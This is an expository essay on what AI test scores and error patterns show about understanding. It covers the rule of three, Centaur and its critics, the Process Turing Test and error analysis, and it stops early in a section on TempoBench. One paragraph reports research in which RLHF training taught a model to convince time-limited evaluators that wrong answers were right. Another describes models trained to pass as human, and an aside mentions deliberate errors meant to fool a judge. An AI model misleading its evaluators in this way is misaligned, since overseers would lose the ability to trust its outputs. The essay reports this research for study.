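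Severity also has critics. Cella and Martin accept the two principles but argue that conventional error rates can show only whether data are compatible with a claim, and that measuring support for the claim requires richer mathematics. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that the measure of severity does not converge as data accumulate unless the threshold for a severe test changes with the sample size.

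The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was more pessimistic about testing. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) discusses a circuit on his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would need. A sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to reveal the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence", and that anyone who wants to show convincingly that a mechanism is correct has to look at its internal structure.

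The remark has an exception, as Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a program has a small finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Testing the table machine on all 10,000 sums would prove that it answers them correctly, but wouldn't show that it can add.

Sober, Mayo and Dijkstra would all give no weight to passing cases that could not have exposed the fault. But Dijkstra wanted certainty that a program is right on every input, and a single untested class of cases rules that out. Understanding is compatible with occasional mistakes, so a test can provide strong evidence of it without showing that errors are absent.

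Sober's method compares whatever hypotheses someone puts forward, and Mayo objects that a person can always invent one afterwards that fits the data perfectly. After a model gives ten correct answers, for example, a doubter can propose that it had exactly those ten stored. Such a mimic would be certain to get all ten right, whereas a model that understands would have only an 82% chance, so the likelihood ratio slightly favours the mimic. A Bayesian can reply that the model was very unlikely to have stored exactly those answers in the first place. Mayo would say that nobody has tested the proposal, since the doubter would have found a similar one whatever the ten questions had been. Both replies seem right, and both are good reasons to describe the mimic before the test.

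### The limit on what n correct answers can show

Some users only want to know how often a model will go wrong, whatever process it uses. If it errs with probability q on each randomly chosen item, the chance of no errors in n independent items is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

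q ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 1%. This means that a system with a higher error rate would do this less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They took it from the statistician James Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 cases. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes similar problems in engineering and environmental safety, where the simplest estimate after no failures is a failure rate of zero, which is useless for guarding against failure.

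A best guess of the error rate is different from the bound. To make one, a Bayesian needs a prior, which is a judgement of how probable each rate was before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can conflict. After 300 trials without an error, one common choice gives an expected error rate of 0.33% and another gives 0.17%. The paper recommends putting all available information into the prior, and warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when people use it in later decisions.

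The same arithmetic gives the chance of missing a particular fault. If a tester meets the fault with probability e per trial, the chance of missing it in all m trials is (1 − e)ᵐ. When e is one in a thousand, 300 trials miss the fault 74% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that ln(1/η)/e trials are enough to keep the chance of missing a fault below η. For a 5% chance, this is about 3/e trials, or 3,000 for the same fault.

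*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) measured faults of this size on school mathematics problems that count as solved on current tests. On one problem template, the error rates of three models ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. A test of 300 random problems would find no errors in the best model 93% of the time and none in the worst 83% of the time, so it could hardly distinguish the two. The failures were concentrated in certain parts of the template, so sampling those parts more often reduced the number of trials needed to measure the error rates.

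These figures hold only for cases from the same source as the test cases. The no-carry machine would get five random two-digit sums right only about once in 400 attempts, but it would pass a worksheet of any length if none of the sums required carrying. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives include very little snow. A fault that appears only in snow would probably go undetected in the tests, but an owner in a snowy region would encounter it on nearly every trip.

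In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs, then revised their output using a checker's feedback until it conformed to the language's rules. All 604 cases eventually conformed, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper limits this bound to cases drawn from the same mixture of four models and prompts. The bound also applies to the models and the checker working together. A design that conforms to the language's rules can still misdescribe the machine.

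*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) attaches each reliability figure to a stated group of users instead of to the model. It also bases the decision to accept a model on the upper bound of the estimated failure rate. In its invented customer-support example, the estimated rate of serious failures is 1.8%, within the limit of 2.5%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the model.

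### Why a score needs a theory of ability

The worked example assumed that a system either has the required understanding or lacks it, and that in each case its answers follow fixed probabilities. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every inference from a score to an ability depends on assumptions like these, which testers of AI models usually leave unstated. To support a claim about ability with a score, testers need a theory of what the ability is and how it produces answers.

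Five theories developed for testing people interpret answers in different ways. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, and nearly all AI tests follow it when they report the average number of correct answers. Item response theory gives each question a difficulty, so success on hard questions indicates more ability. Cognitive diagnostic models list the skills that each question needs, and Bayesian network models add that some skills depend on others. Response-time models also use the speed of the answers. Speed means little for a language model because it depends on the hardware, but the amount of computation the model spends on a problem may be informative.

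The cognitive diagnostic model is closest to the worked example. Each question has a slip probability s, the chance that someone with all the skills gets it wrong, and a guess probability g, the chance that someone without them gets it right by luck or by a shortcut. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of (1 − s)/g, and an error has one of s/(1 − g). The worked example set s at 0.02, and g at 0.95 for familiar items and 0.60 for unfamiliar ones.

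Jo and Wilson applied four of the theories to the same answers from seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But although one Qwen model was equally accurate at naming words in a category and at spotting sarcasm, item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. One attributed poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning, while the other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge and produced markedly higher estimates of the models' social reasoning from the same answers.

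All five theories treat errors as random noise around an ability, and Jo and Wilson argue that AI models break this assumption. Changes in wording, settings or earlier conversation can shift a model's results systematically. A typical benchmark has only one wording of each question, often written by the same team, so a tester cannot separate the model's ability from the effect of that wording. Testing several wordings of each question helps, as long as they resemble the ones people naturally use.

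*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that researchers must not only choose a theory of an ability but also test it rigorously before it can support conclusions from scores. Factors irrelevant to the ability can raise a score as well as lower it, which makes them hard to detect. Without favoring any one theory, Jo and Wilson ask testers to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks are structured and which sources of variation they held fixed, and to check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

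One objection is that developers need quick, simple scores to compare versions of a model. Another is that a test only has to predict what will happen in use. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes but reply that people also use the same scores to make broader claims about progress. The 3/n bound can predict failures in use without any theory of ability, as long as the future cases come from the same source as the test cases. But someone who says that a model understands a subject is also predicting how it will handle unfamiliar cases, and needs a theory of what the model has learned to explain why its success should carry over to them.

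## Models trained to reproduce human or expert-looking answers

Testers usually have to guess what a model has learned, but in a few experiments researchers trained models to look competent or human and then checked what else the models had learned. The argument from imitation ought to be strongest in these experiments.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens of answers written by ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the trained models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests, the trained models closed little or none of the gap between the original small models and ChatGPT, except on kinds of tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy, and the raters mostly didn't notice.

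Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the common practice of rewarding a model for answers people approve of. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each response, which was either an answer to a question about a long passage or a computer program. Training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The evaluators therefore noticed fewer errors, although the model was still making at least as many. People with more time would have caught more of them, so the size of the effect depends on the evaluators.

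The answers in both experiments were meant to be correct. Work from 2025 and 2026 has also trained models to predict human behaviour, including its mistakes. Such a model succeeds by predicting a wrong answer whenever a person would give one. Its success could support the claims that it understands the task and that it works as a human mind does, but critics have disputed both.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on records of psychology experiments. The records, called Psych-101, cover 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each is a plain English transcript of one person's session. It gives the instructions, then describes what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. In one experiment, the participant repeatedly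 picks one of two slot machines and learns how many points it gave. Training kept Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted an added set 0.15% as large. Only predictions of the participants' choices were scored, so Centaur was not trained to write the instructions.

The team measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. A model that is certain and right scores 0, and one that splits its probability evenly between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment. On the remaining 10%, Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with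 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Predicting new participants in familiar experiments is a mild test, and Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on unfamiliar experiments. In the usual two-step task, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. A new version used magic carpets, which appear nowhere in Psych-101. Centaur scored 0.51 on it, Llama 0.63 and a specialised model 0.61, where lower is better. On a slot-machine task with three machines, a number Centaur had never trained on, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and a specialised model 0.98. On questions based on the American law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. If those questions had the test's usual five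 options, however, guessing equally among them would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reports good fits on six more unfamiliar kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

The team also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. On a slot-machine task it averaged 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78. In economic games, its accuracy was 64% when predicting people but only 35% when predicting an artificial player with matched statistics. Human participants had shown a similar gap. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur the first model to handle all these tasks "just like a human subject".

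### Taking away the task

If Centaur predicts people's choices because it understands the task, it should do badly when information about the task is removed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted human behaviour best. Two were problems resembling slot machines, one asked for judgements from several cues, and one was about planting trees in two gardens.

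| What Centaur received | Fit compared with the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Instructions and session record | Better on all four tasks |
| Session record only | Better on all four |
| Session record with a misleading instruction | Better on all four |
| The sequence of choices only | Significantly better on two of the four |

The misleading instruction was to always output J after the marker that opens a choice. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as "Please choose option A", which is not the paper's wording.) A model that obeyed would have made very different choices from the participants. Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Without instructions, or with the misleading one, it also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions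 and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. They add that it did significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it made some use of the context.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record after the instruction showed somebody who plainly wasn't following it. A sensible person making the same prediction would have ignored the instruction too. Removing the instructions has a similar problem, which Liu and Ding recognise, because the record reveals much of the task. One line of the gardening record describes a tree's leaves and branches and shows that the participant pressed J for no points, when accepting the tree would have earned 50. A reader can work out from this that the task is to accept or reject trees.

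The sequence of choices alone contains no such clue, and Centaur's success with it on two tasks is the most damaging result. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) found the same thing in a separate analysis. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when it received no psychological task, and did worse than them on other tasks once Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. A person who has pressed J nine times may well press it again, and a model can use the earlier presses to predict the next one without any information about what J does.

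How far the shortcut goes is another matter. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed parts of the prompt in stages. They ran the main comparison with eight of the models on 27 experiments. For a task with k options, they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score).

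R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. R was 0.84 without the instructions, so they mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found. Oh and Gobet then kept the layout of every trial but replaced its content with vague phrases, such as "a shape" for "a big black square" and "some points" for the number won. R fell to −0.12, and to −0.26 when only the choices were left. About three-quarters of the total loss (75.7%) came from hiding what participants had seen and what feedback they had received.

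On average, these models needed the content of the experiment, not just the history of choices. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but did not hold across the 27 tasks in Oh and Gobet's set, which included those two. Liu and Ding had picked the tasks where Centaur's advantage was greatest, and a participant's habits may be unusually easy to exploit in those tasks.

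Negative values of R mean that the models scored below chance. A model with no useful information can score at chance by spreading its probability evenly, so these models must have made confident wrong predictions, probably because the altered prompts were unlike anything in their training. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar prompts rather than the missing content.

Another check by Oh and Gobet avoids the problem by changing only the order of the trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trial was independent of the rest. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the trained models' predictions. In another experiment, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions there, as it should. The evidence is limited because there was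 only one experiment of each kind, but a model that simply continued a run of key presses would have had trouble with the first experiment.

Oh and Gobet also found that all fourteen of their trained models beat the best model not trained on human choices when tested on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen unfamiliar experiments. Size hardly mattered in the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of Centaur, but it mattered a good deal in the unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a familiar experiment, and therefore how much a psychological theory could improve, but they do not offer the models as theories of how people choose.

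The team behind Centaur did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's work. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same people, contains the closest thing to an answer. On new tasks outside Centaur's training set, its training on human choices still improved the fit, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.10. This counts against the idea that Centaur had only memorised its experiments. It doesn't settle whether the improvement came from a grasp of the tasks or from habits that people show in new and old experiments alike, such as repeating a choice.

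Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". That seems fair for the claim that Centaur understands instructions. But Oh and Gobet have shifted some of the burden back to critics who make the broader charge that such models ignore the task altogether.

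### Matching people without working like them

Even if Centaur does use the content of its tasks, it might not choose in the way people do. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it models behaviour without cognition. They mainly object that the method could fit almost any regular data. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a Centaur trained on invented data showing that pattern would presumably predict it well. By Mayo's standard of severity, a good fit from such a method is no evidence about how people work.

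Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show by experiment that a good fit is easy to achieve. They took five general language models that had not been trained on Psych-101 and gave each a retrieval system, which looked up a description of the two-step task's reward scheme and added it to the prompt. Lower scores are better. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58. Centaur had the best score, 0.51, but all five beat the specialised model's 0.61. Only the difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095).

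The models came close to Centaur on one task without quite matching it, and even this comparison is shaky. Centaur's score was based on the probabilities it assigned. Da Pelo and colleagues could not get these for every model, so they asked each one for 150 replies per decision and counted how many matched the person's choice. They used a setting meant to make a model give the same reply every time, so the counts may not reflect the model's probabilities. They call their statistical tests approximate for reasons like this.

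The retrieved text had included reward information for the current trial, which a participant learns only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it in a control experiment, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 expected from random guessing. The close fit had depended heavily on information that participants didn't have when they chose. The experiment shows that a good score can come from a process quite unlike a participant's, but it gives little reason to think that any capable model could do what Centaur does under the same conditions.

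Da Pelo and colleagues made a similar point about brain activity. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal states predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues showed their models an example, asked them to write down activation values for 14 brain regions at each decision, and reported that these values could correlate highly with real scans. The example already contained a typical profile across the regions, so copying it would produce some correlation. This is a good reason to distrust correlations of this kind, but their test did not examine the models' internal states, whereas the Centaur study did.

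The more durable part of the LAPITHS paper is its argument against inferring a shared mechanism from shared behaviour. It rates Centaur from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centaur gets 0.96 for matching human performance on the two-step task, but only 0.17 for having the mechanisms that psychologists think people use in it, such as learning from each reward as it arrives and a memory of limited size. It gets 0.37 for the range of abilities covered, and 0.42 overall. Changing the scores' weights by up to 30% moves the overall rating between 0.32 and 0.51. Defenders of Centaur could dispute which mechanisms belong on the list, and the exact figure depends on that choice. But a rating based only on behaviour would have put Centaur near the top.

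### The Process Turing Test

If outputs can match while the processes differ, perhaps testers should look at finer details of behaviour. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach the Process Turing Test. Three of the paper's four authors work at Proof of Human, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest in telling people from machines. Two of the four also worked on Centaur.

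The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and collected 150 runs from AI agents, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents saw screenshots of the same web pages that people used, and a program carried out their clicks and key presses. For each task, the researchers recorded one overall result, such as accuracy or points, and several process features. In a task with four decks of cards, for example, these features included how often a player stayed with a deck after a win and left it after a loss. In memory tasks, they included how often a player recalled the right items in the wrong order.

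On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' overall results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The team then trained a classifier on each task to separate people from agents. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. On the 13 matched tasks, classifiers that used process features averaged 0.88, while those that used only the overall result averaged 0.55. On a picture-selection test like those websites use to block bots, people and agents scored alike but could be told apart by the order in which they clicked the tiles.

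The gap between 0.88 and 0.55 is slightly inflated because the process classifier used several measurements and the other used one. The team also selected the 13 tasks because the overall results matched, so a low figure for those results was almost guaranteed. Some features probably reflect the screenshots and automatic clicking more than how the models think. "Process" here means recorded behaviour, such as clicks and choices, and the team did not inspect the model's internal computation.

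Anything recorded can become a training target, and Rmus and colleagues tried this next. They used three tasks that work as text: the card decks, a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning, and a task in which people pay to uncover information before deciding. They trained open models of five sizes in two ways. One method taught a model to predict each action that people took. The other added a penalty whenever its process features differed from the human average:

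L = L_actions + λ Σₖ wₖ [(fₖ − μₖ)/σₖ]².

Here L_actions is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting people's actions, fₖ is the model's value for feature k, μₖ and σₖ are the human mean and standard deviation, and λ and wₖ set how much the features count. If a model had just picked deck C and now had a 30% chance of picking it again, its tendency to repeat on that turn was 0.30. Training averaged these values over a session and pushed the result towards the human average.

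| Model | Average distance from people, in standard deviations | Sessions that a classifier took for human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 20% or less |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 20% or less |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 20% or less |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained on actions | 0.40 | 42% |
| Trained on process features | 0.22 | 66% |
| Trained on actions, tested on another task | 0.62 | 17% |
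| Trained on process features, tested on another task | 0.66 | 20% |

Training on the features made the models much harder to detect, and the largest one passed for human in 90.5% of its sessions. But when the classifier used features of the same task that had been left out of training, the average pass rate fell from 66% to 39%, only slightly above the 34% for models trained on actions. On a different task the advantage disappeared, and the distance from people tripled. The models had learned to reproduce human values for the features chosen for training. Rmus and colleagues tested only three tasks this way, with people from a single recruitment site, so training on a broader set of tasks might transfer better. Centaur, which had trained on 160 experiments, passed for human far more often than models trained on a task other than the one being tested.

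### Mistakes as a training target

One of the features in the card-sorting task concerns perseveration, which means continuing to follow an old rule after it has changed, such as sorting by colour when the new rule is shape. Psychologists use this mistake because in a person it shows difficulty letting go of the old rule. In a model trained to match the human average, it shows that training penalised any other rate of mistakes, so the model can make the same mistake without having that difficulty.

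Turing anticipated the problem with his machine that errs on purpose, and his sample conversation may contain an example. The judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about 30 seconds the answer comes back as 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and the error is the kind a person makes by forgetting to carry into the hundreds column. If the error was deliberate, a judge who took it as a sign of a tired person adding by hand would have drawn the conclusion the machine's designer intended.

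People learn in two ways in the two-step task. Suppose a spaceship goes to the planet it seldom visits and the participant finds treasure there. The simple response is to take the same spaceship again. A participant who uses what they know about the routes will switch to the other spaceship, because it usually flies to the planet with the treasure. Some people mostly do one, some mostly do the other, and many do both. Centaur reproduced that spread, including the people who learned in the less effective way, so Da Pelo and colleagues gave it full marks for human-like errors, but they rated its mechanisms at 0.17.

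Orr and colleagues also object that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur receives. In a test of quick reactions, people often make mistakes because they have to respond fast. A transcript imposes no time pressure, so a model that predicts those mistakes from the text reproduces the effect without its usual cause.

Training can also make a model behave less like people. The 2026 paper by Binz and colleagues used a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people to compare models before and after developers turned them into assistants. The assistants were worse at predicting people's responses in almost every comparison. The average decline was 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason step by step towards correct answers and 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the decline from instruction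 training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. These effects are small. Binz and colleagues suggest that the original models had absorbed human biases from text and that training for correct answers overwrote them. If so, whether a model makes human-like mistakes depends largely on what its developers rewarded.

A model trained to reproduce a particular human mistake is about as likely to make it as a person is, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the mistake is little evidence of understanding. In that case, human-like errors are no better evidence than human-like successes. They are better evidence when the model wasn't trained to make them, either directly or through a large collection of human behaviour, but this is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

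A model trained to reproduce human errors can also show that it works differently from people by failing to make mistakes. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests and that simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article on the site Kritik Bakis, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory. People commonly manage about seven. Centaur had trained on records of people forgetting digits, because Psych-101 includes a digit-recall experiment. But people forget because their memory is limited, whereas Centaur's prompt contains the whole list. Centaur had probably learned how often people make mistakes on lists of the usual length, and on a much longer list it gave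 the right answer.

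## What patterns of error show about how answers are produced

The argument about Centaur's memory for digits is an example of error analysis, which works back from wrong answers to the procedure that produced them. It assumes that the same procedure also produced the right ones, and it has five steps:

1. Collect the system's wrong answers, with some right ones for comparison.
2. Group the wrong answers by what they have in common.
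3. Propose a procedure that would produce all of these answers, right and wrong.
4. Use the procedure to predict answers to new questions, including the particular mistakes it should make.
5. Ask the new questions, and revise or drop the proposal if the predictions fail.

Almost anyone can invent a rule to fit a few mistakes after seeing them, so the evidence comes mainly from the last two steps.

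### Children's arithmetic

A child who writes 52 − 27 = 35 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. If so, the child will get 58 − 23 right and write 33 for 61 − 34. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a computer system that looks for faulty rules like this one, which they called bugs. They wanted to identify a pupil's mistakes and explain why the pupil makes them.

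*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report on the project, describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he answered at random. He wrote 114 for 923 + 481 and 28,991 for 27,493 + 1,509. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. In the first sum, 3 + 1 gave him 4, 2 + 8 = 10 gave him 1, and 9 + 4 = 13 gave him another 1. He did the same in multiplication. For 68 × 46, he wrote the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48 and then the 2 from 6 × 4 = 24, giving 24 as his answer.

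A word problem about a family's car journey required the boy to add 2,975 and 1,828. He correctly chose to add the numbers but answered 3,191, as his rule predicts. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. The boy had understood the problem, as an analysis of his error would have shown.

To find such rules automatically, the researchers divided each skill into small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and wrote an average of two or three faulty versions of each. Their program ran these versions, alone and in combination, on a pupil's problems and kept any that reproduced the pupil's answers. Different faulty versions often give the same answer to a problem, so the choice of problems affects how well the program can tell them apart.

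The group built a game called BUGGY to teach this to teachers. The computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug, and the players set it problems until they think they have found the bug. They must then answer five new problems as the pupil would. One team saw the pupil write 13 for 17 + 5. A pupil could get 13 by adding up all the digits, or by adding the carry back into the column it came from, so that 7 + 5 = 12 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. The team then set some similar sums for which the two rules give different answers, and decided that the pupil was using the second rule.

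| Sum | Correct answer | Team's rule | Adding all the digits | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 5 | 22 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 21 + 39 | 60 | 51 | 15 | 15 |
| 51 + 1,707 | 1,758 | 1,758 | 21 | 21 |

Setting more sums like the first would have made the team more confident in their rule without testing it against the other rule. BUGGY's test is meant to include two problems that the pupil with the bug gets right, because a good account of a bug also has to predict which problems the pupil will still get right.

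One bug can lead a child to develop another. A child who lines numbers up on the left treats 185 − 13 as 185 − 130 and writes 55. With 185 − 75, the same child gets 185 − 750, which looks impossible, and may start taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column to get an answer. In 1980, Brown and Van Lehn presented a theory that predicts which bugs pupils will develop as they learn a skill. By then the group had used BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of pupils.

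Errors can also reveal knowledge that correct answers would hide. Young children learning English often say "goed" after a period of correctly saying "went". They hardly ever hear adults say "goed", so they are not repeating it. They have learned the regular way of forming the past tense and applied it to an exception. "Goed" is therefore better evidence that a child grasps how English verbs work than "went", which the child could have memorised. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko tested for such rules by asking children about invented words, and most could give "wugs" as the plural of "wug".

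A child who says "goed" has generalised beyond the examples, but the error doesn't show whether the child uses a rule or a network of associations, since both can generalise. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network on English verbs, and it made similar mistakes although nobody had given it an explicit rule.

### Word overlap and sentence meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen applied this kind of reasoning to language models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). BERT and other models of the time did well on a test of whether one sentence implied a second. In the usual data, the second sentence tends to follow from the first when it reuses the same words, so a model could succeed by checking for shared words.

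The researchers wrote sentence pairs for which this shortcut fails. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that simply could not parse the grammar should have guessed and been right about half the time. Instead, the models accepted most of the false implications and scored far below half, as the shortcut predicts. They improved greatly when the researchers added similar pairs to their training data, so they could have learned something better than the shortcut, but their original training had not required it.

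### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) derived its predictions about language models' errors from the task they are trained on, which is predicting text. A model trained this way will favour probable text, so it should make more mistakes when the correct answer is an improbable string of words, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. It should also do worse on rare tasks than on common ones that are equally hard.

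A shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is a good test of whether a model's accuracy depends on how probable the answer is, because decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd one. In experiments, several models decoded ordinary sentences more accurately than odd ones. Models were also better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a probable sequence.

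McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models but, like them, was more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable. Probability also affected its accuracy at decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists and swapping certain words with the ones before them.

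o1's 47% accuracy on improbable sentences is good evidence that it was decoding, since expectation alone would almost never produce an improbable sentence. Its answers seem to have combined an imperfect decoding with a preference for likely text. Doing better on likely sentences doesn't show that o1 didn't know how the cipher works. A person deciphering a smudged message would also do better with an ordinary sentence, because expectation helps to fill in the letters that are hard to make out. *Embers of Autoregression* similarly describes it as remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode ciphers at all.

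Rare tasks gave a less clear result. At first, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Its scores were so high that they might have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It was also better at decoding messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places, which is common on the internet, than messages shifted 12 places, except when the messages were highly probable.

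Earlier work had found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B also did well on the familiar shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on others. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. The instructions helped most on the uncommon shifts, perhaps because they included how to wrap around at the ends of the alphabet. If so, some mistakes on rare shifts came from missing one detail of the procedure.

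*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also predicts errors from the training task, but with a mathematical argument. It shows that producing only valid text is harder than telling valid text from invalid text. A well-trained model that matches the distribution of its training text should make certain kinds of error, though a model can avoid errors by not matching that distribution.

Researchers disagree about why models fail at long, repetitive calculations. Some have taken the failures as a sign that reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity, or that models cannot combine simple operations into longer ones. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes instead that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text to use at each step, accumulate until they cross a threshold and change the output. The paper uses this idea to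 derive a formula for how accuracy falls as a task becomes more complex. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, which are roughly the amount of noise per step and the number of plausible wrong tokens.

The formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, with some deviations. A fall in accuracy on longer problems therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks the procedure. Testers also need to look at how accuracy falls and which wrong answers the model gives.

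### Naming too many causes

Models' errors follow a pattern on *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025), a test of causal reasoning. Each problem gives a model the rules of a small simulated machine and a record of what the machine did. The model has to follow the machine step by step in one task and name the inputs that were necessary for a particular result in the other.

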